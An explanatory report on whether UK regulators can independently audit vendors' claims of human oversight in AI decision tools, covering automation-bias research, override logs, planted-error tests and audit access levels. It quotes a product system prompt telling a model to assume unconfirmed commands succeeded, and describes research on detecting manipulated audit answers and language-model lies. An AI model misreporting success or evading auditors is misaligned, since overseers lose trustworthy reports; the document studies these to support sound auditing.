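# Can any UK regulator independently audit a vendor's claims about human oversight in the design of an AI system?

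## What an oversight claim says and what an audit of it would require

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system, overrule its outputs or stop it. Employers, lenders and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit payment, and the companies that sell these systems often make an oversight claim, which is a statement that a person stays in charge of the result. Buyers may rely on this claim when they decide that a system is safe and lawful to use, and the people whose cases it handles have no way to test the claim. The United Kingdom has no AI Act and, as of December 2026, no AI regulator, so any independent check by a public body, covering how the system works as well as the paperwork around it, would have to come from a body that Parliament or ministers set up for other purposes.

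The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it on real cases, such as an employer, a bank or a police force. The reviewer is the person, normally on the deployer's staff, who looks at an output and accepts or rejects it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy at the time, defines the roles a little differently in its guidance *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024). There, a "developer" is anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI systems, and a "deployer" is anyone who supplies or uses an AI application to provide a service to an end user. A company that sells a finished product could fit both definitions.

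The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring works only if the relevant information reaches the reviewer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action that deals with the risk. Much of this depends on the software, because a caseworker cannot weigh a fact that the screen leaves out or press a button that the vendor never built. Drawing on earlier research, Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

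The design level of oversight is what the product itself permits, forces or sets as a default. The deployer's policy is a separate layer. For example, a staff handbook may tell reviewers to read the whole file before they accept an output, while the product opens on a list with an "accept all" button. An auditor who reads only the handbook will miss that the product lets reviewers accept outputs without reading the files.

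### One claim in five parts

In this invented example, a vendor sells a fraud-screening tool to a government benefits office. The tool compares each benefit claim with other records, scores it and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The vendor states in its brochure that "a trained caseworker reviews every flag before any payment stops". Anyone who says this and means that the caseworker is a real safeguard is committed to five things.

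1. No route to action bypasses the caseworker. The vendor's design mostly fixes this. The software either can or cannot stop a payment without a caseworker's decision, and a bypass may sit in an obscure setting: automatic suspension above a very high score, say, or a timer that confirms any flag nobody has opened within ten days. The deployer can also create a bypass of its own, by connecting the tool to its payment system so that a flag alone triggers a hold. A hold "pending review" is an awkward case, because the money has already stopped by the time the caseworker opens the file.

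2. The screen shows what the caseworker needs in order to disagree. This too is mainly a matter of design, although the deployer supplies the records. Say the tool flags two claims because they share a bank account. A caseworker who sees only "high risk: 91" has nothing to argue with, while one who sees the shared account next to a record that the claimants are married can reject the flag in a minute. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring gets worse when relevant information is hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. They add that explanations and transparency do not guarantee understanding, so a screen full of reasons is only a start.

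3. The caseworker has time and authority. The deployer fixes most of this through caseloads, targets, training and job grades. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and when they worked through a hiring case they found that two formally designated overseers risked a diffusion of responsibility between them. The vendor still has some influence. If accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval, the product makes agreement the cheaper choice.

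4. A rejection takes effect. The design has to clear the flag, release any hold and keep the matter closed. A tool that scores every claim afresh each night might raise the same flag the next morning, or pass the old score to another office after the caseworker has dismissed it. The deployer's payment system has to act on the rejection as well.

5. Caseworkers do catch errors. No feature and no policy can guarantee this. Somebody has to measure it.

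The override rate, meaning the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, does not show how many wrong outputs they catch. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell wrong outputs from right ones on imperfect evidence and may accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 flags, 300 of them wrong, and caseworkers reject 100. The deployer could calculate the 10% override rate from its logs. If 60 of the rejected flags were wrong, caseworkers caught 20% of the wrong flags and let 240 through. If all 100 were wrong, they caught a third. If they had rejected flags at random, they would have caught about 30 wrong ones, or 10%. To distinguish these cases, an auditor must find out independently which flags were wrong, because the logs do not contain that information.

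So the vendor is making a claim about things it only partly controls. It may not know how many files each caseworker handles in a day. If the benefits office repeats the brochure's sentence to claimants, it can vouch for its staffing but may never have seen the code. Inspecting only the office could confirm that caseworkers have time and authority but miss a timer in the software. A code review could find the timer but wouldn't show whether anyone reads the files.

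The brochure's sentence also covers only one kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people watch results in aggregate and retrain or redesign the system. The sentence would still be true if caseworkers rejected the same kind of mistaken flag 500 times, nobody told the vendor, and the tool kept making the mistake. Gaube and colleagues offer developers, auditors and regulators a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene at each layer. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. It would give an auditor of the fraud tool a good list of questions, but the auditor would still have to check the answers given by whoever filled it in.

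### Five conditions for an independent audit

In an audit, someone who did not build or run a system or organisation examines it against a stated standard. To audit the fraud tool's oversight claim, a UK public body would need legal power over the vendor, technical access to the product, the right expertise, a standard to judge against, and independence, including the freedom to publish what it finds. A body that lacks any of these could still do useful work, but it would have to take part of the claim on trust.

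An auditor needs legal power over the company that built the tool. Power over the benefits office alone would cover caseloads, training and the office's own connection to the payment system, but not the vendor's code unless the contract gave access to it. DSIT conceded in its 2024 guidance that some sector regulators may be able to place legal responsibility only on deployers, and would have to encourage developers' accountability through non-statutory measures. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. It also found that the law does not target those who create and shape the systems.

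A legal right to information is of limited use if the auditor receives only a slide deck. The auditor also needs technical access, which means seeing enough of the product to find ways around human oversight. Testing the fraud tool with invented claims would reveal some faults. But an auditor who cannot read the code and the configuration could easily miss a timer that runs for ten days or a setting that only one customer has switched on.

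An audit would require more than software engineering expertise. Designing a fair test of whether caseworkers catch errors is closer to experimental psychology, and judging which flags were wrong requires a good knowledge of benefits rules. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template, they found that thorough answers needed people who work directly with the system on the task, as well as technical specialists and people who understand AI governance and ethics.

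An auditor would also need to know what counts as a pass. "Reviews" might mean forty seconds or forty minutes, and "trained" might mean a single video. If caseworkers catch 20% of wrong flags, an auditor can report the figure but cannot say that the claim has failed unless somebody has set a threshold. DSIT suggested technical standards that regulators might cite, including one, then still in development, on the controllability of automated AI systems. It concerns the ability to intervene in a system's operations and interrupt them. That would help an auditor check whether a caseworker's rejection takes effect, but not whether caseworkers catch errors, since a person can have full control of a system and still not notice its mistakes.

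An independent auditor does not rely on the vendor for fees, future access or permission to report. Independence also requires publishing the findings. If only the vendor sees them, another office considering buying the tool has no more information than the brochure provides, and a claimant whose payment has stopped has even less.

### The UK's sector-by-sector approach

A Conservative government set out the present arrangement in a March 2023 white paper. Existing regulators were to apply five principles within their remits. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust, and they should be suitably transparent and explainable. The other three principles concern fairness, accountability (including governance), and people's ability to contest a harmful decision and obtain redress. The principles have no statutory force. DSIT's guidance describes them as voluntary and lets regulators decide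 how to consider them.

None of the five principles names human oversight or requires anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. The words "effective oversight" appear under accountability and governance, but they refer to governance of the supply and use of AI systems, not to a caseworker looking at a flag. A regulator could examine parts of the benefits claim indirectly. Transparency is relevant to what the screen shows, and the controllability standard appears under safety. Contestability lets the claimant challenge a decision, usually after the harm is done.

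Labour kept the structure after it took office in 2024 but changed its emphasis. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, a law firm's survey of ten regulators, the white paper's plan was for regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, while Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan encouraged them to promote AI innovation in their sectors. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, quoted in the survey, told Parliament in November 2025 that AI is "already regulated in the UK" on a context-specific basis. The ten include regulators for finance, energy, communications, medicines, aviation and gambling, but none has welfare benefits, the fraud tool's field, as its sector. That leaves bodies whose remits cut across sectors, chiefly the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found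 that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI and that the gaps leave some people without redress, which is part of its case for a new regulator.

Responsibility for AI policy moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, an official fact sheet, gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says he also leads a new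 AI Taskforce, whose chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. The fact sheet does not mention the ICO, and Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, a trade press report, noted that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the ICO.

After the move, the department that leads the spread of AI through the public sector also houses the government's main team of AI testers, which bears on the team's independence. AISI could not in any case compel a vendor to open a product. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, that AISI is not a regulator and works through voluntary cooperation. The committee's list of ten gaps in the UK's framework includes the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Its main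 subject was the most capable general-purpose models, but both gaps also correspond to conditions that an audit of a benefits tool would have to meet.

Narayan (2026) told the same committee's chair in a letter of 23 September that the government was still examining how existing institutions and the regulatory framework need to respond. In October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he called for machines that leave human beings in charge. He also compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without the means to enforce them.

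The Prime Minister went further on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records his "core principle" that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and another is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. These two guardrails together come close to describing an oversight claim and an audit of it. However, they are proposals for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At home, the Prime Minister has so far asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

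## Experiments and field studies on whether human reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It is the main reason to doubt that a person who reviews every output will catch the wrong ones. Researchers can measure it in experiments because they decide in advance which outputs will be wrong, but a benefits office doesn't know which of its fraud flags are mistaken. An auditor checking whether the office's caseworkers catch those mistakes would need two figures that the experiments produce: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake.

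### Detection rates in controlled experiments

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human reviewers catch errors in a clerical task. The researchers paid 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand, which let them control how many were wrong and in what way. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions affected later trust. The researchers scored only the other seven, of which four were wrong.

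Detection depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of garbled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught 31% of errors that required applying the rules from the tutorial, fewer than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A mistaken fraud flag may well resemble these harder cases, because the suspicion can be unfounded even when every detail on the caseworker's screen is accurate.

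In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected an AI's figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting takes effort. The experiment supports this, but these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other factors. Even if overall accuracy is equal, missing more errors matters in a benefits office, where a wrong flag left in place can harm a claimant far more than dismissing a correct one harms the office.

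A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference to how many errors they caught, and neither did the first three figures. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a screen whether their answer was right or wrong, so an auditor could not have identified the mistakes from timestamps. Slower participants did catch more errors once the researchers controlled for other factors, but they also overruled more correct figures.

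Crowdworkers have little at stake and no training in the field, but wrong AI suggestions also mislead professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a test of AI agents, summarises an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In another experiment that the paper describes, people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, so the use of AI may not be the only cause of such errors.

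Other experiments give much lower figures, partly because they count something else. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the researchers counted automation bias only when someone switched to a wrong suggestion. The rates were 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. This count leaves out anyone who missed a problem because the system raised no alert. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses the rate at which participants agreed with the AI. On that measure, a person who correctly accepts good recommendations looks biased. A vendor that quotes a low rate of automation bias may have used any of these definitions, so to judge whether reviewers catch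 errors, an auditor needs to know how many wrong outputs they accepted and how many they rejected.

Researchers also dispute how far laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no such evidence used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Other studies of that kind did find the bias, but it was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That is plausible, but the mammogram result is a large exception.

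Real workplaces also differ from experiments in ways that could make detection worse. In the mammogram experiment, three in ten suggestions were wrong, as were four of the seven scored figures in Beck's experiment. A commercial tool might be wrong only once in fifty cases, and its reviewers may use it for years. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that reliance on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. A professional's sense of duty could improve detection, but experiments that last an hour or less cannot show which effect is larger.

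### Reviewers in real offices

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. The system was simple by today's standards and only added up points based on 24 pieces of information about each person. It came with a familiar claim of human oversight, that the score was advisory and a clerk had the final say. The software let the clerk accept or refuse each result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article written as the government prepared to scrap the scheme, reports that early statistics indicated clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results.

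Other evidence makes it doubtful that clerks trusted the score, or that the score was nearly always right, as that figure might suggest. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44% to staff instead of job centres.) Working conditions also discouraged clerks from using the button for disagreement. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

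Some clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the score as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the category to suit what the unemployed person wanted, so not all of the rare overrides corrected errors. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same scheme, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human attention and neglected the setting. It groups the factors that shaped the clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, so an auditor with access only to the software would have missed the first three.

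Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the scheme as part of a wider examination of the job centres. It found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because the scoring treated women differently from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the category that received the least help. It could reach those conclusions without knowing how many errors clerks caught. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled the law behind the scheme unconstitutional, and the government withdrew the scheme the following year.

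Results were more encouraging at a child-welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, which let researchers study how workers responded to known errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the call workers changed their decisions in response to the tool but did not always follow it, and that they could guard against some of the wrong scores. The paper identifies their access to administrative records with the correct information as a key reason. A vendor can design a product to provide or withhold that kind of access.

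*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects examples of human oversight working badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores that recommended release, which raised detention rates, and they often decided more harshly against Black defendants than against white defendants with the same score. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers are catching errors.

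### What override logs can prove

As with the fraud tool, an override rate alone does not show how many errors reviewers catch. In the table below, three very different reviewers each check 10,000 outputs and reject 2% of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overruled | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything; tool wrong 2% of the time | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
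| Catches one error in five; tool wrong 10% of the time | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 2% |
| Rejects 2% at random; tool wrong 10% of the time | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 180 | 2% |

The first reviewer is perfect, and the third might as well be choosing at random. Green notes that, under guidance from the ICO and European data protection authorities, a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to look closer, but a limit on agreement used as a pass mark would fail all three reviewers, including the perfect one. Staff could also meet any target by rejecting more outputs at random.

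The log is more useful if the auditor also has an independent estimate of the tool's error rate. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of results they override, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If the Polish score put one person in ten in the wrong category, clerks who overrode 1% of results caught at most a tenth of the errors. If it was wrong for one person in a hundred, they could have caught nearly all of them. Finding the actual error rate would require agreement on which category was right for each person, which is partly a policy question in a scheme for rationing help.

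For many tools, an auditor can get the estimate by drawing a random sample of outputs that reviewers accepted and asking specialists to decide those cases again without seeing the tool's answer. In a sample of 500, the specialists should find no errors if the first reviewer in the table accepted the outputs, and about 41 if the second did. The method is slow, and specialists also make mistakes. But it uses real errors, and the auditor needs nothing from the vendor if the deployer holds the case files.

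Logs are better at disproving an oversight claim than at supporting one. The claim is false if a log shows that a payment stopped before any caseworker had opened the file, or that a reviewer confirmed 300 flags in five minutes. A log without such signs is compatible with both good and very bad oversight.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, fourteen stress the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that the research supports none of these approaches. Adding a token reviewer is enough to get around a restriction on solely automated decisions, people with discretion tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, and none of the policies that require meaningful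 input defines it. He also finds the usual remedies inadequate, because explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

Green's second step is that agencies adopt algorithms they would not trust on their own because they believe the promise that a person will check the results. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics objected. If Green is right, an untested oversight claim can do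 harm even when it is literally true, because it makes buyers less careful about the tool.

He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before they use it. He doesn't conclude that governments should drop human review or ban algorithms. He leaves open how well oversight could work at best. Some experiments have improved results by asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But he doubts that better design can solve the whole problem, since agencies adopt algorithms to outperform their staff and then ask the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes.

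Those who think that design can make oversight work accept much of this. Gaube and colleagues cite Green when they warn of an illusion of control, but they distinguish three human roles: handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails; error detection; and "synergy", in which person and machine together do better than either would alone. Much of Green's evidence concerns synergy in a very hard setting, where judges and others had to improve on predictions that nobody could yet check. The Allegheny call workers had an easier task, because they could compare a score with records that contradicted it. Similarly, Beck's participants did well on errors that were visible in the table and badly on those that required judgement. The distinction does not explain every failure, because the London officers could check facial recognition matches and still believed far too many.

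Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, start from four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues then asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The researchers drew twelve considerations for interface design from these workshops. They studied how overseers experience the work, so nobody yet knows whether the interfaces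 that participants sketched would help overseers catch more errors.

The two sides differ less about policy than Green's title suggests. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, supports human oversight but wants continuous and rigorous assessment of whether it works, because oversight without such assessment could make matters worse for the people affected. Green would demand the evidence before an agency adopts the tool. Neither position allows a buyer to rely on the vendor's claims alone. There is no agreed test of whether oversight works. Gaube and colleagues concede that it is hard to turn legal requirements for oversight into measurable criteria, and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough.

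### Planted-error tests

A planted-error test mixes known wrong outputs into a reviewer's ordinary work and measures how many the reviewer catches. Airport security has used such tests, called threat image projection, for more than two decades. Software in the X-ray machine inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener, who doesn't know which bags contain a projected image, either raises the alarm or lets the bag pass. The machine then reveals the test and records the result, so managers can calculate detection rates for individual screeners and types of threat.

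The method needs changes for an AI tool. A caseworker has to find out why a machine's conclusion is wrong, rather than spot a dangerous object as a screener does, so each planted case needs a file that contains the reason. In the benefits example, the tester might invent a claimant, flag the claim because of a shared bank account, and include the marriage record that explains it. The tester also has to ensure that the system can't send letters or stop payments because of a test case. The test must also include outputs known to be right, since a caseworker who rejected everything would score 100% on the planted errors.

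Suppose that caseworkers catch 130 of 200 planted errors, or 65%. Another set of 200 would give a slightly different figure by chance. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share caught and n is the number planted. Here the margin is 6.6 percentage points, so the range is about 58% to 72%. If caseworkers caught 13 of 20, the share would still be 65%, but the range would be about 44% to 86%. If a standard required reviewers to catch at least half of all errors, an auditor could clearly conclude from the first result that they met it, but could not tell from the second because its range extends below 50%.

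An office with 20 caseworkers, each handling 50 flags a day, can collect 200 results in ten working days if one flag in fifty is a planted test case. That is enough to give a figure for the whole office, but ten results per caseworker are far too few to judge anyone individually. The formula also treats every result as independent. If three of the 20 caseworkers miss nearly everything, the uncertainty about how a different group of staff would perform is greater than the formula gives.

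The kind of errors planted in a test can matter more than the number. Beck's participants caught obvious slips 82% of the time and errors of judgement 31% of the time. Reviewers with those rates would score about 77% on a test with 180 slips and 20 errors of judgement, but about 36% if the proportions were reversed. A vendor that designed its own test could pass it honestly by planting easy errors, which is a strong reason for someone else to choose the errors. The best ones to use are probably the tool's own mistakes, found by having specialists re-examine a sample of accepted outputs.

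Staff who expect a test will probably pay more attention. Airports test staff continually, partly to make that extra attention normal. An auditor who announced a two-week exercise would measure reviewers while they were more attentive than usual. A continuing programme could answer some questions that laboratory experiments leave open, such as whether detection falls after a year with the tool or at the end of a shift. It could not fully reproduce the rarity of real errors, because each planted error makes errors slightly more common. A good result in one office also would not show that the product is well overseen everywhere, because another customer may give its reviewers half the time.

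## What technical access an outside auditor would need

An auditor can run a planted-error test at the benefits office with little help from the vendor, but the test can't show whether a timer in the software automatically confirms flags that nobody has opened. Checking that requires examining the product itself, and the vendor controls most of the access to it.

### From black-box queries to staff interviews

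AI auditors borrow terms from software testing to describe levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see the outputs, which for the fraud tool would mean submitting invented claims and recording the scores. White-box access also shows the system's code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it calculates for each answer). Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the raw score behind a yes-or-no flag. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" only for access to the model's internals. It classes source code as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests.

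Human oversight depends on parts of a product further from the model. An auditor would need to see the caseworker's screen, each customer's settings and the logs of who did what and when, and to talk to the people who use the tool. These records may be poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists weak logging and incomplete documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and notes that many developers regard documentation as optional because the industry moves so fast.

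Settings can matter as much as code. Many products now run on a general-purpose language model that the vendor configures with a system prompt, written instructions that users never see. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the system prompts of 88 commercial products and found that about 40% contained at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One prompt told the model that if a command did not produce the expected output, it should "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed". Anyone supervising that product could see an unconfirmed report of success. If the fraud tool used a language model to summarise files for caseworkers, a similar instruction could hide the weak points in a flag, and an auditor who tested only the underlying model would miss it.

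Documents are the easiest evidence for a vendor to hand over, and often the weakest. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates structural information, which shows how a company intends to govern its systems, from procedural, operational and technical information. It warns that structural information reveals little about what happens in practice. Even an audit report may be weak evidence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, found that laboratories' reports often left out the data outsiders would need to check their claims. One report simply asserted that all its comparisons had come out as expected.

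### Why black-box tests can miss a bypass

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, mostly black-box. Some companies wanted audits to stay black-box. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output testing.

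Casper and colleagues argued that querying a system can prove that a failure exists, but that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that none does. A system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors who can only query it have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot examine one component separately from the rest. A developer that knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

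The first of these problems is serious for the claim that a caseworker reviews every flag. Suppose the fraud tool bypasses the caseworker and stops a payment in one flagged case in 1,000. An auditor who submits 200 random cases has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing no bypasses, and would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even 3,000 cases wouldn't reveal a ten-day timer if the auditor opened every flag on the first day.

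Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a better case for black-box testing than Google did. They argue that it is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, works regardless of the system's internals and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs deeper access, which Cen helped to measure two years later.

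### How much access three audit tasks needed

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) reports an experiment that varied three resources at once: access to the model, the number of queries and computing power. The researchers simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to do the auditor's job using the information they gave it. The probe's size represented computing power. Access increased in steps, from the model's final answer to the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and then to the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

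In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a tool flags 30% of one group and 20% of another, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data and allowed the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

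Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to measure it. The auditor's main problem is having too few outputs. For example, if an auditor submits 50 claims from each of two groups and the tool flags about 30% of each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or about 9 percentage points. With 5,000 claims from each group, it falls below 1 point.

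In the second task, the developer was dishonest. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar input that got the opposite answer. The probe had to tell these manipulated answers from honest ones. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

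With access to only the final answer, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries it made. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it still carries traces of what the developer really asked the model. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes probes with very few queries or parameters. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but extra computing power rarely helped.

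The third task was to detect lies by four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. On average, access to one hidden layer raised a probe's score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could not fully replace that access. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. But the best-equipped probes averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, and extra transcripts often made that result slightly worse.

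An auditor should therefore decide what to ask before deciding how much access to demand. A large number of cases may be enough to learn whether the fraud tool flags one ethnic group more than another. More cases of the same kind won't help if the auditor doubts that the vendor is returning the tool's real answers. This worry is realistic, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a company engineering its product to pass a test.

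Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks do not represent all audits. Most of their models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the lies came from a benchmark. Other methods might get more from the same resources than their probes did. The larger gap for an oversight claim is that none of the tasks included a reviewer, a screen or a stop button.

### Access and levels of assurance

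*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers audits of the whole companies that develop the most capable AI systems, not just their models. It proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust an audit.

At Level 1, auditors spend a few weeks or months with black-box access to several versions of a system and limited internal information. They take the company's statements largely at face value. Level 2 takes months and adds grey-box access, samples of logs, records of incidents and decisions, and interviews with staff across the company. Auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they confirm that the system they tested is the one customers use. Level 3 gives them white-box access for several years and authority to examine anything. Level 4 uses unannounced inspections and several independent teams to catch deliberate deception.

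Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that Level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and Level 2 around $1 million or more, and that the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

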